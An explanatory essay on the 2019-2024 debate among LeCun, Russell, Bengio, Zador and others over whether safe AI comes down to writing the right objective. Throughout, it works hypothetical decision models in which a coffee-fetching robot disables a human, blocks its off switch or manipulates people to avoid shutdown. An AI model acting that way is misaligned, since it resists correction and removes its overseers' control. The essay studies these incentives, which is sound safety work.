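# Does AI safety come down to designing the right objective? The public debates from 2019 to 2024

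## Objectives, subgoals and the argument before 2019

In artificial intelligence, an objective is the quantity that engineers build or train a system to maximize. For a chess program it is winning the game; for a system that picks the posts in a news feed it might be the number of clicks. People choose these objectives and can choose badly. Suppose a company makes a household robot that plans better than any human, and the company's engineers write the robot's objective. Does the robot's safety depend only on how well they write it?

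From 2019 to 2024, a handful of well-known researchers argued in public over whether AI safety comes down to designing the right objective. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador broadly held that a machine given a sensible objective and some safeguards will be safe. Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and Steven Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to write such an objective, or how to be sure of fixing a mistake in time. Melanie Mitchell doubted the danger for other reasons.

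LeCun was chief AI scientist at Facebook and a professor at New York University when he and Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the magazine article that set off the exchange. Zador was a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Russell was a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun for work on deep learning, taught at the University of Montreal and directed Mila, the AI institute there. Tegmark was a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Byrnes, a physicist by training, worked on the safety of brain-like AI at the Astera Institute, also a non-profit. Mitchell was a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute.

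### The vocabulary

Engineers often write an objective as a cost, which the system makes as small as possible. This choice doesn't change the system's behaviour. A delivery van that minimises minutes of lateness behaves exactly like one that maximises the negative of that number.

Researchers use a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of a decision-maker, to reason about what an objective leads to. An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. For example, a vacuum-cleaning robot might have a battery that is either full or low. Each hour, the robot can clean a room for a reward of 1 or recharge for a reward of 0. If it cleans on a full battery, the battery has a 50% chance of being low afterwards. If it cleans on a low battery, it has a 50% chance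 of being stranded, after which it earns no more reward. Recharging always fills the battery.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. A robot that never recharges cleans an average of about four rooms before it gets stranded. A robot that recharges whenever its battery runs low cleans for two hours in every three, so it cleans about sixteen rooms in a day. Recharging is therefore part of the optimal policy, although battery level is not part of the reward. With one hour left in the day, however, the optimal policy is to clean even on a low battery, because getting stranded no longer reduces the total reward.

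Recharging here is an instrumental subgoal, worth pursuing only because it serves another goal. The robot would still need to recharge if its job were delivering letters instead of cleaning rooms. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with a wide range of final goals have reason to pursue the same few subgoals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.

A designer can read a short reward function, find nothing wrong with it, and still have little idea what behavior it will produce. Russell's essay *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, from about 2017, uses backgammon to contrast a simple reward function with the complicated utility function that follows from it. The reward function takes one line: zero until the game ends, then a number between −192 and +192 depending on the result and the stakes. The utility of a position halfway through the game, meaning the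 total reward to expect from there on, is a very complicated function because it averages over every future roll of the dice.

The last term, value alignment, means making a system's objective, and the behaviour it produces, match what people want. Russell traced the worry about misaligned objectives to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. He also traced it further back, to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. In an essay for the online magazine Edge, Russell complained that his field had concentrated on maximising whatever objective it was given, and that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions".

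He also explained how an objective can do damage just by leaving something out, in a 2014 comment quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*. If the world has *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values, because doing so doesn't lower its score and may raise it slightly. The vacuum robot's reward counts rooms and ignores the time of day, so the optimal robot cleans at three in the morning. If people care a great deal about one of the ignored variables, the optimum can do far more harm than disturbing someone's sleep.

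### Omohundro and Bostrom on subgoals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument about subgoals its modern form. His *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008, argues that AI systems with harmless goals may still do harm. It says that a sufficiently advanced system of any design will tend to study and improve its own workings, turn its goals into an explicit utility function and guard that function against modification. The system will also tend to protect itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He concluded that such systems need careful design, but did not claim that no design could work.

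Omohundro's favourite example was a chess-playing robot. In the talk accompanying the paper, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the robot resists when people try to turn it off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argued more briefly that a robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, while members of his lecture audiences had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

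*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objected with some justification that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space that the program searches. An ordinary chess engine compares moves of the pieces, so it can't represent a power switch or act on one. Omohundro's argument therefore applies only to a system whose model of the world includes the switch and whose actions can affect it. A robot that plans its way around a house with people in it might well be such a system.

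Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, named the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought it to a much larger audience. The thesis holds that certain intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed five: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own intelligence, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. He paired this with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. On that view, one cannot count on a very intelligent machine to work out for itself that it ought to be kind.

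Bostrom's argument for self-preservation starts from a goal that extends some way into the future. An agent that still exists later can usually do something then to advance the goal, so it has a reason to keep existing. The vacuum robot has the same kind of reason to recharge, but only until the day is over. Bostrom thought that such reasons would not always end once a modest goal had been met. A machine asked to make 32 paperclips can, after making them, still raise the probability that it has succeeded by counting them repeatedly, with more equipment. Each check adds less than the one before, but if nothing else in the objective competes for its time, a maximiser keeps checking and acquiring the means to check.

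The subgoal of keeping one's goals unchanged bears most directly on whether people can repair a bad objective. Suppose the owner of the vacuum robot plans to replace its objective with one that rewards quiet. The robot would then clean fewer rooms, which is worse by its current objective, so a robot able to foresee this would have a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom considered this subgoal in a sense more fundamental than survival, because software can move between bodies or copy itself, so only its goal has to persist.

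He also hedged his claims more than people who cite him tend to. An agent might deliberately alter its own goals, for example so that others can trust its promises. One with capable rivals, or without cheap technology, may gain little from seizing resources. Even where the subgoals do hold, they aren't enough to predict an agent's particular actions. He also disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He pointed out that filing a tax return is a convergent subgoal for people in modern societies, even though nobody has a drive to do it.

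### LeCun, Russell and the coffee

LeCun thought the whole worry came from reading human nature into machines. In the BBC's *Intelligent Machines*, an interview from 2015, he called robot takeovers in the style of *Terminator* or *Ex Machina* entertaining but not realistic. People do bad things to each other, he said, because their brains come with an instinct for self-preservation, a need for food that leads to a need for power, and a desire to reproduce. He saw no reason to build robots with drives of that kind. (One link in his own chain is instrumental, though. The people he describes seek power because they need to eat.)

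He gave more detail that same month in a Tech Insider interview, which appears on Business Insider as *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*. He thought AIs would probably have emotions of some sort, since he took emotions to be the effect of basic drives and of anticipating rewards. But he said they "will not have these destructive 'emotions' unless we build these emotions into them", and that builders could put in altruism instead.

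Bostrom would have agreed with much of this. His 2012 paper begins by warning against anthropomorphism, using the example of old magazine covers on which bug-eyed monsters carry off women, as though a giant insect would find them attractive. He wrote that an artificial mind need not care about food, injury or reproduction for their own sake. But he denied that this settles the matter, because a machine indifferent to its own survival can still need to survive to finish its task.

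Russell's shorter version of the same reply was that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, contrasted LeCun's Tech Insider interview with Omohundro's work and added this line. In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), Russell told the audience to repeat it three times a day.

That year Russell also directed the argument at LeCun by name, in *Vanity Fair*. The magazine reported LeCun's remark to the BBC, and Russell called the idea that machines would have no self-preservation instinct "simply and mathematically false". He argued that a machine told to fetch the coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", so any goal gives it a reason to preserve its own existence. He added that if you threaten the machine on its way to the coffee, it will kill you, because it has to counter any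 risk to the coffee. LeCun later pasted the passage into the Facebook thread that *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces.

These two steps do not have equal support. A coffee robot's objective gives it some reason to stay on, provided it can foresee being switched off and do something about it. The claim that it will kill somebody also requires that killing is within its power, that killing is the best available way to remove the threat, and that nothing else in its objective counts against it. Russell made such conditions explicit in 2019 with a small decision model, but he left them out in an interview. LeCun thought any competent designer would address the last condition through what else they put in the objective.

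### Three claims

Part of the trouble was that LeCun's side was defending several things at once. Three separate claims run through his interviews and the later debates:

1. Dangerous behaviour appears only if someone builds in a drive for it.
2. Safeguard terms can rule dangerous behaviour out.
3. People can correct mistakes in the objective before those mistakes do great harm.

Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell attacked the claim about built-in drives, and as a general statement it is false. Because the claim is worded as "only if", a single counterexample is enough to refute it, and the coffee robot is one. How often anything similar happens in systems that people build is a separate question, which researchers addressed after 2019 with formal results on power-seeking. LeCun and Zador nonetheless revived the claim at the start of their 2019 article, reasoning in the subtitle that AI never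 needed to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct.

The claim about safeguards does not depend on winning that argument. A safeguard term is an addition to the objective, or a limit on the system's choices, meant to exclude harmful actions. For example, subtracting 10 points for every hour the vacuum robot cleans at night lets its owner sleep. LeCun was relying on this kind of remedy, and on the good sense of engineers, when he answered questions on Quora in 2016. City AM's *Phew! Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat* reported his view that an existential threat from AI was not impossible, but "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen".

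Russell answered that intelligence and care may not be enough. *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* compares devising enforceable restrictions on a superintelligent machine to writing tax law without loopholes when superintelligent tax evaders are looking for them. Even a rule that sounds obviously right can be wrong. After Russell's TED talk, the host asked whether one could hardwire a machine to comply whenever any human tries to switch it off. Russell called that a terrible idea, because nobody wants a five-year-old on the way to preschool to be able to shut down a self-driving car at speed. The example shows that one simple rule fails in one ordinary case, but not that a longer list of rules must fail too. The general point rests on the tax comparison, and how much that comparison proves depends on how hard the machine searches for gaps and how much harm a gap allows.

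If the list has gaps, safety depends on people being able to correct the machine. The oldest proposal for doing so is the off switch. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Russell (2016), in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, mocked the modern version for assuming that superintelligent machines would be too stupid to think of that possibility. Bostrom's point about goals implies that an agent has a reason to resist having its objective repaired as well as being switched off. LeCun's fallback, on Quora, was a second AI built to destroy the dangerous one. He said the second would win if the two had equal computing resources, as a tiger, a shark or a virus can kill a human of superior intelligence. His examples show that the less intelligent party sometimes wins, but correction also requires somebody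 to notice the mistake and act on it while the machine can still be stopped.

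## The coffee robot exchange of September 2019

Zador and LeCun published *Don't Fear the Terminator* on *Scientific American*'s blog network on 26 September 2019. LeCun posted a link on Facebook, and Russell, Bengio, Zador and several others joined him in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread. Much of it is about a robot that fetches coffee, and whether anyone would be foolish enough to build one that kills people.

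### The article

The article begins with HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its spaceship's crew to save itself, and Skynet, which starts a nuclear war in *The Terminator*. LeCun and Zador thought that science fiction had come to assume, almost as a natural law, that a clever enough computer will do whatever it must to survive, including ruling over humans. They blamed this on a confusion between intelligence and the drive to dominate, which people find hard to separate because intelligence helped our primate ancestors to dominate others and so to reproduce.

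They defined intelligence as only the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. Intelligence helps an animal survive, as horns do, but it doesn't supply the animal's goals. Those come from instincts that evolved through natural selection. AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

LeCun and Zador then asked readers to imagine that humans had descended from some other clever animal. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance, though males occasionally fight over them. LeCun and Zador concluded that the urge to dominate correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence, and added that the humans who seek power are rarely the smartest.

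Bostrom could have accepted nearly all of this, since he also argues, in his orthogonality thesis, that intelligence doesn't determine an agent's final goals. But the article doesn't cover subgoals, and HAL is an awkward example for its argument. In the film, HAL tells an astronaut that the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it, which sounds more like the reasoning of Omohundro's chess robot than an animal instinct.

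The only safeguard the article offers is Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Many of Asimov's stories are about robots that cause trouble even though they follow his laws. LeCun and Zador were more worried about people using AI as a weapon, failures in systems that lives depend on, and jobs. They cited a prediction that AI might in the long run displace 47% of American jobs. They wrote that even if armies of superintelligent robots fought a third world war, the robots would remain under human command.

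### Russell's decision model

A commenter named Elliot Olds wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist a shutdown, because a shutdown would stop it from making money. He said LeCun had never addressed this point directly.

Russell replied with a small Markov decision process. The agent's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal policy includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that nobody had given this agent hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct. He said the result couldn't be addressed because it was a simple mathematical observation.

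Russell gave no numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that the human switches the robot off on the way. If the robot simply goes to get the coffee, its expected reward is 0.99. If it disables the human first, it is certain to deliver the coffee, so its expected reward is 1. A robot that maximises expected reward will therefore disable the human, however small the difference.

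Russell's "however small" holds only if pressing the button carries no penalty. In that case, the robot would press it even if the chance of a shutdown were one in a million. If pressing the button used battery power worth 0.02, doing so would yield 0.98, and the robot would leave the human alone.

This is the counterexample to the claim about built-in drives. Alex Turner, who later proved theorems on the subject, complained that nobody in the thread was asking how likely such behaviour is across different objectives. In *Human Compatible*, published two weeks after the article, Russell (2019) wrote that "more or less" any definite objective gives a machine a reason to preserve itself, which is a little more careful than his claim in *Vanity Fair* that "any goal whatsoever" does. Researchers still start from this argument. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) opens with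 the book's coffee passage and then looks for an exception in machines whose goal is to be shut down.

### LeCun's replies

Bengio asked LeCun what he thought of Russell's point. LeCun said he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well, but it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines and "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them moronic objectives. He listed five replies. Three concern what people could do once something had gone wrong. These are about adding new terms to the objective later, the physical weakness of machines, and building a second machine to stop the first. The other two concern the incentive itself.

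One argument was that the robot's interest in self-preservation disappears once it has brought the coffee, so you can turn it off then. This is correct in the example, because the robot has no more reward to earn after the delivery and a shutdown would not reduce its reward. But an owner may well want to stop a robot halfway, for example if it is about to walk into a child, and at that point it still has a reason to resist.

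The robot's incentive to disable the human also lasts as long as the job. Suppose the robot fetches one coffee every morning for a year, and each morning there is a 1% chance that the human switches it off permanently before it delivers. It can expect to deliver about 96 coffees. If it disabled the human on the first morning, it would deliver 365, a gain of about 269.

LeCun's other reply covers jobs like this. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent and very powerful machine open-ended objectives without some safeguard terms. For the robot with a single coffee to fetch, any penalty above 0.01 for disabling the human is enough. With a penalty of 0.02, for example, disabling the human yields 0.98, which is worse than leaving the human alone. The robot with a year's work needs a penalty above 269, but a designer can set one that large.

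A very large penalty can keep the robot from doing its job if the penalty also covers accidents. Suppose the designer subtracts a million points whenever a human gets hurt, and carrying hot coffee has a one-in-a-million chance of scalding somebody. The expected penalty is then 1, which is more than the 0.99 that the robot can expect from fetching the coffee, so it stays where it is. This is a nuisance rather than a danger, and a designer would soon notice it, but somebody still has to choose the size of the penalty with the rest of the robot's work in mind.

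### Zador's force field

Zador questioned whether switching off the human is the optimal solution. A robot that isn't omnipotent takes a considerable risk when it attacks people, because they may retaliate. They might also have built protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robot. In the example, if retaliation would stop the robot from delivering the coffee, any chance of retaliation above 0.01 makes attacking worse than leaving the human alone, even if the designer forgot to add a penalty.

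Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio* preserves an earlier comment in which LeCun gave a reason to expect retaliation to succeed. He argued that because heat and the speed of light limit how much computing fits into a given space, a smarter machine will be larger and need more power, which makes it easier to attack. The argument is strongest for a machine that stays in one place, but Bostrom had already pointed out that software can copy itself.

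An omnipotent robot would have no reason to fear retaliation, but Zador pointed out that it could also stay on in countless ways without killing anyone, such as by putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He concluded that killing all humans would almost never be the optimal strategy.

The robot's expected rewards below show how the force field affects the example. They assume that the robot can block its off switch, that the effort lowers its reward by 0.001, and that nothing in the objective forbids this.

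| What the robot does | No safeguard | Penalty of 0.02 for disabling the human | 2% chance of retaliation for disabling the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the human and the switch alone | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disables the human | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Blocks the switch | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Without a safeguard, disabling the human scores 0.001 higher than blocking the switch. With either the penalty or the chance of retaliation, the robot leaves the human unharmed and blocks the switch. So LeCun and Zador were right that it takes very little to turn this robot away from killing, since a penalty or a risk of just over 0.001 is enough. But the robot still has the same reason to avoid a shutdown, and it now does so by blocking the switch, which no term in its objective forbids.

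Russell objected to this too, replying that a robot that prevents anyone from ever switching it off "is also one of the things we are trying ...". If its objective contains another mistake, nobody can stop it. Asimov's First Law doesn't obviously help, because a force field around a switch injures nobody.

Retaliation could in principle protect the switch as well as the human. If blocking the switch also carried a 2% chance that people would stop the robot before it delivered the coffee, blocking would yield 0.979 and the robot would leave the switch alone. But people would have to notice that the switch no longer worked and have another way to stop the robot.

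The two men also argued about what the model proved. Russell compared Zador's objection to saying that 2+2 isn't 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. Switching off the human was optimal in the MDP he had defined. Zador answered that the killer robot was like solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but not a natural solution. Russell was right about his own model, where the robot has no better option than pressing the button, but Zador was right that a robot in the real world would have many more options. However, the option he mentioned was another way of losing control of the robot.

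### More terms, more loopholes

In *Human Compatible*, Russell says the logician Moshe Vardi suggested telling the robot to fetch the coffee "while not disabling your off-switch". Russell answered that the robot could obey this and still surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas, or zap anyone who came near it. He again compared the problem to tax law and called it the loophole principle, which holds that if a clever enough machine has an incentive to reach some outcome, people will generally fail to write rules that prevent that outcome or an equivalent one.

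Escaping the risk of a shutdown gains the robot 0.01 in reward, so it will take any option that does this and reduces its reward by less than 0.01. Penalties on violence and on blocking the switch rule out two options, but the robot could still talk the human into going out for the morning, which might lose it 0.002 for the time taken and leave it with 0.998. The robot accepts the risk of a shutdown only when every way of escaping it, including those the designer never thought of, would reduce its reward by more than 0.01.

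*Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, describes the same pattern and gives three conditions for expecting it. The machine must choose actions by their consequences, or by some similar search. It must work in a domain too complicated for anyone to list all the alternatives to a forbidden act. And it must lack a complete account of what people value, because otherwise one could tell it to avoid anything of low value.

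Noughts and crosses fails the second condition. If you forbid a program to play in the centre, you can check every other square and be sure that none of them is equivalent to the centre. LeCun's approach is safe in a case like that, and it may also be safe for a coffee machine that runs on rails behind a counter. It is much less likely to be safe for a robot that can talk to people and move around their house.

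A designer could also try to penalise the result instead of listing the acts. Suppose the robot's penalty is twice the amount by which it reduces the chance of a shutdown. Disabling the human lowers that chance by 0.01, so the robot loses 0.02 and ends up with 0.98. Blocking the switch yields 0.979. Leaving everything alone still yields 0.99, the highest of the three. The penalty also covers tricks that nobody foresaw, so it is much closer to what LeCun needs than a list of penalised acts.

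But suppose the human is more likely to switch off a robot that drips coffee on the carpet, and that wiping up the drips would halve the chance of a shutdown to 0.005. The robot would gain 0.005 by wiping them up and lose 0.01, so it leaves them there. The designer now has to distinguish good ways of making a shutdown less likely from bad ones. That requires knowing a good deal about what people want, and the simple term was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

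### Why would anyone leave out the brakes?

LeCun thought Russell was treating the problem as much harder than it was. He wrote that the behaviours Russell worried about were "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective". He compared Russell's argument to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which he accepted as true, but he asked why we would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes.

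A robot that plans to get the highest score looks for ways around a penalty, at least if it has the kind of options described above, whereas a car's engine doesn't look for ways to keep the wheels turning while the brakes are on. The comparison better suits a limit that the machine can't affect at all, such as a motor too weak to hurt anyone. Later in the thread, LeCun also remarked that early cars had no seat belts and early jetliners lost their wings. He meant that engineers fix such mistakes, but the same examples show that competent people do leave out safety features.

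Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, took a position between Russell's and LeCun's. She agreed with LeCun that it would be odd to give a machine the goal of fetching coffee and the ability to kill people without also giving it priorities, so that it understands that coffee isn't worth a human life. She told Russell that it would be easy to build an unaligned coffee machine, but asked why anyone would. Unlike LeCun, she didn't think adding simple terms to the objective would solve the problem. She called value alignment fundamental and still a research challenge, and hoped to get closer to solving it by combining symbolic reasoning with machine learning.

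Richard Mallah, of the Future of Life Institute, answered that Russell also wanted value-aligned AI, but that there are too many caveats to add them all to an objective function. He also said that people have strong social and economic reasons to make money from AI before it is safe enough. This second problem doesn't depend on the first, because a company in a hurry might not wait to add the caveats even if somebody produced a complete list.

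Russell replied to Rossi that building machines that aren't aligned with our values is "what we are doing, all the time". AI researchers normally assume a fixed and known objective, which he called the standard model. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* explains that under this model, we define the objectives and the machine does the rest. He gave Rossi the example of social media systems that maximise clicks. Another was photo-labelling software that minimises its total number of errors, and he mentioned Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer whom Google's photo service had labelled as a gorilla in 2015. Under an objective that only counts errors, that mistake is no worse than confusing two breeds of dog. It could happen without anyone at Google being stupid, because using the usual objective was enough.

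These examples support Russell's claim that ordinary engineers easily choose a poor objective. They are weaker evidence that engineers would be as casual with a machine that could kill people, which is the kind of machine LeCun was discussing when he made his remark about stupidity. Russell saw no hope of working out the right objective in advance and building it into the machine, and he proposed machines that are uncertain about what people want.

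Bengio then tried to sum up the argument, which he thought came down to whether people can handle misaligned objectives. He wasn't certain that they can, but it seemed reasonable to him to think that they will be able to in future. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were perhaps satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing the problem, while Russell wasn't, given the stakes. The figure was Bengio's guess, and neither side offered its own. Zador agreed with much of the summary and accepted that value alignment is important and unsolved, but he still thought that talk of killer robots distracted from more serious problems.

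Bengio also questioned LeCun's appeal to common sense. He wrote that people easily do stupid or greedy things, and asked how anyone could guarantee that no one would ever release a dangerous AI. If the machines are powerful enough, it isn't sufficient for most designers to include safeguards.

### Orangutans and the strength of subgoals

LeCun also had an argument against the coffee robot that didn't depend on safeguards. He claimed that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives. Otherwise, he asked, how could one explain the lack of domination among non-social animals such as orangutans?

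He had a point about the robot with a single coffee to fetch, which gains only 0.01 points by making sure it stays on. Suppose it also had a survival instinct, in the form of 10 extra points for still being on at the end of the day. Leaving the human alone would then yield 0.99 × 11, or 10.89 points, and disabling the human would yield 11. A penalty would have to exceed 0.11 points to deter the robot, eleven times as much as before, and the robot would still have a reason to resist after delivering the coffee. But a subgoal is as strong as the difference it makes to the final goal, which can be very small or very large, and the robot with a year's work had 269 points at stake without any survival instinct.

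Orangutans are also less peaceful than LeCun suggested, as he had half admitted in his own article. Scott, Banes and colleagues (2024), in *Flanged males have higher reproductive success in a completely wild orangutan population*, studied wild orangutans in Gunung Palung National Park in Borneo. Flanged adult males, which have large cheek pads and can be twice the size of unflanged ones, avoid each other or fight. Unflanged males who were with a female lost their place in 60% of encounters with a second male. A flanged male lost his place only once, to another flanged male. *Possible Male Infanticide in Wild Orangutans and a Re-evaluation of Infanticide Risk* reports that 81% of the males followed for at least five days at Gunung Palung had wounds from other orangutans.

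Some evidence also supports LeCun's picture. Scott and colleagues saw only six interactions between flanged males in seven years, too few to work out a ranking. *Conflict resolution in socially housed Sumatran orangutans (Pongo abelii)* found a low rate of aggression among captive animals that lived together, even though it defined aggression broadly.

Male orangutans do dominate each other when they compete for a female, but flanged males seldom meet. An animal that sought dominance only when it was useful might behave in much the same way, because it would gain little by ruling over neighbours it hardly ever sees. The example therefore can't show that instrumental subgoals are weak, but it gives some support to the article's original claim about intelligence, because a fairly intelligent animal can get through most of its life without trying to control others.

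LeCun also relied on instrumental subgoals being strong elsewhere in the thread. He said that laws give people subgoals such as not stealing, because people want to avoid punishment. Laws wouldn't work very well if instrumental subgoals were always feeble.

At one point LeCun wrote that until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous AI, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell called this a very weak argument. He said the worry applied to any system that optimises a fixed, known objective, and that one didn't need to know how a future system would get better at this to see that it would be a problem. LeCun replied that essentially no AI system of the day was autonomous. Engineers trained a system on an objective in advance, he said, and it then did its task without regard to that objective, so it could not devise a new strategy. He said machines that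 could devise new strategies existed only in games and simple simulations.

This was a fair description of most AI in 2019. A program that labels photographs doesn't plan, so it wouldn't use a force field. But this is an argument about when the problem will arrive, and LeCun wanted to build the machines that would cause it. In the same thread, he was already explaining what an autonomous system's objective would need to contain.

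## Whether a bad objective can be corrected in time

LeCun said that an autonomous system's objective would need a trainable part, so that its handlers could teach it to behave properly without reprogramming it. He expected this to work because people have corrected one another for millennia, by teaching children how to behave and by using laws to restrain adults as well as companies and governments, which he considered superhuman already. He thought machines would be much easier to correct, because education and laws can only add incentives on top of a person's instincts, while engineers can change a machine's objective directly by modifying its firmware, the software built into its hardware.

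By this stage, the participants in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* were arguing less about whether designers would make mistakes and more about whether they could fix them. The two sides also came closest here.

### Four points and a disagreement

Near the end of the thread, LeCun offered Russell four statements that he thought they might both accept:

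1. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives.
2. Objectives must therefore be updatable.
3. People must update them whenever bad effects emerge.
4. There should be an easy way to train minor aspects of an objective through simple interaction, much as people educate children, instead of by programming.

The first statement is a significant concession, because LeCun had started by saying that only very stupid people would leave the safeguards out. If nobody can predict all the consequences, sensible people will sometimes leave out a safeguard that turns out to matter. Safety then depends on people correcting the objective before it does great harm.

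LeCun also said they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with an objective that was both badly designed and "(somehow) un-modifiable".

His "somehow" suggests that he couldn't see how this would come about, but there are at least two ways. The machine might prevent the change, as the coffee robot does when it blocks its off switch. Or the people who control the machine might not want to change it, which is what happened in some of Russell's examples. (LeCun himself later proposed a design in which one part of the objective is immutable on purpose.)

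### What Facebook's objective showed

LeCun's main example of a successful correction was Facebook, his employer. He said it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. It had also limited the spread of clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends over content directly from publishers. He called the story unremarkable, saying that people take measures to correct bad side effects when they emerge.

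Russell replied that this supported his own argument, since Facebook stopped maximising clicks because they were the wrong objective. He wrote that the platform wasn't especially smart but had great power because it reached billions of people for hours every day, and that its engineers had still made this mistake.

The example supports both men, because they were defending different claims. It shows that capable engineers can choose a bad objective for a powerful system and that they can replace it. Russell accepted that Facebook's ability to reset the objective was fortunate. But he assumed that the platform was still optimising some fixed objective, and added that the platform belonged to a corporation built to maximise another, profit, so "we cannot switch it off".

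The replacement had problems of its own. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reviewed internal documents about the 2018 overhaul of the news feed, which Facebook had designed to boost "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Jonah Peretti of the media company BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that the overhaul was making it hard for news videos and articles on self-care and animals to reach people. He had a financial interest in the matter because BuzzFeed made its money from posts that spread widely on Facebook. But Facebook's own researchers, who had no such interest, wrote in internal memos that the changes were making the feed "an angrier place", according to CJR's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021). Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reported that the company defended the overhaul and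 attributed partisan divisions to history.

Favouring posts from friends was one of the corrections LeCun had praised. The memos show that a correction can introduce a new mistake, and this one was harder to spot than the old one because a company can count clicks more easily than it can measure anger. They don't refute LeCun, because he already says in his third point that people should update an objective again when the new version causes harm.

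Time spent was also hard to get rid of as a goal. In February 2026, Mark Zuckerberg testified in a Los Angeles trial over whether social media platforms deliberately addict and harm children. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) reported that the plaintiff's lawyer produced a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of raising the time users spent by 12% in 2016. According to Education Week's *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids' Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026), Zuckerberg said that Meta, formerly Facebook, used to have such goals but had deliberately moved away from them to focus on usefulness.

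The lawyer also showed jurors later "milestones" in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* reports that Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable. The milestones don't contradict LeCun, because he was talking about Facebook and because ranking software doesn't necessarily maximise a number in a planning document. But if managers still track time spent, engineers have a reason to choose changes that increase it, even after removing it from the software's objective.

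### Externalities and oil companies

LeCun said that the problems Russell described were about how to design incentives so that companies and other entities work for the common good. He considered these to be problems of law, economics and ethics that had nothing to do with AI as such.

Russell agreed that economists were making essentially the same point when they talked about externalities, the damage that a price leaves out. In his terms, an externality is something the objective doesn't mention that gets damaged when a system optimises that objective. A government can measure a factory's pollution and charge for it, so correction is possible unless the polluter is too powerful. But Russell thought it was very hard to put a cost on changing what people want or believe. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Russell recommended against using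 it with a fixed objective in systems that deal with people, because such systems would learn to manipulate people to increase their reward.

LeCun also claimed that an existential threat to humanity has to be explicitly designed to be one. Russell answered with climate change, which many people consider an existential or near-existential threat. Nobody designed it as a threat, he argued, but people did create corporations, which maximise a fixed objective. He wrote that fossil-fuel companies had anticipated global warming five decades earlier and had run a campaign that outwitted everyone else, winning in the real world even though they lost the academic argument.

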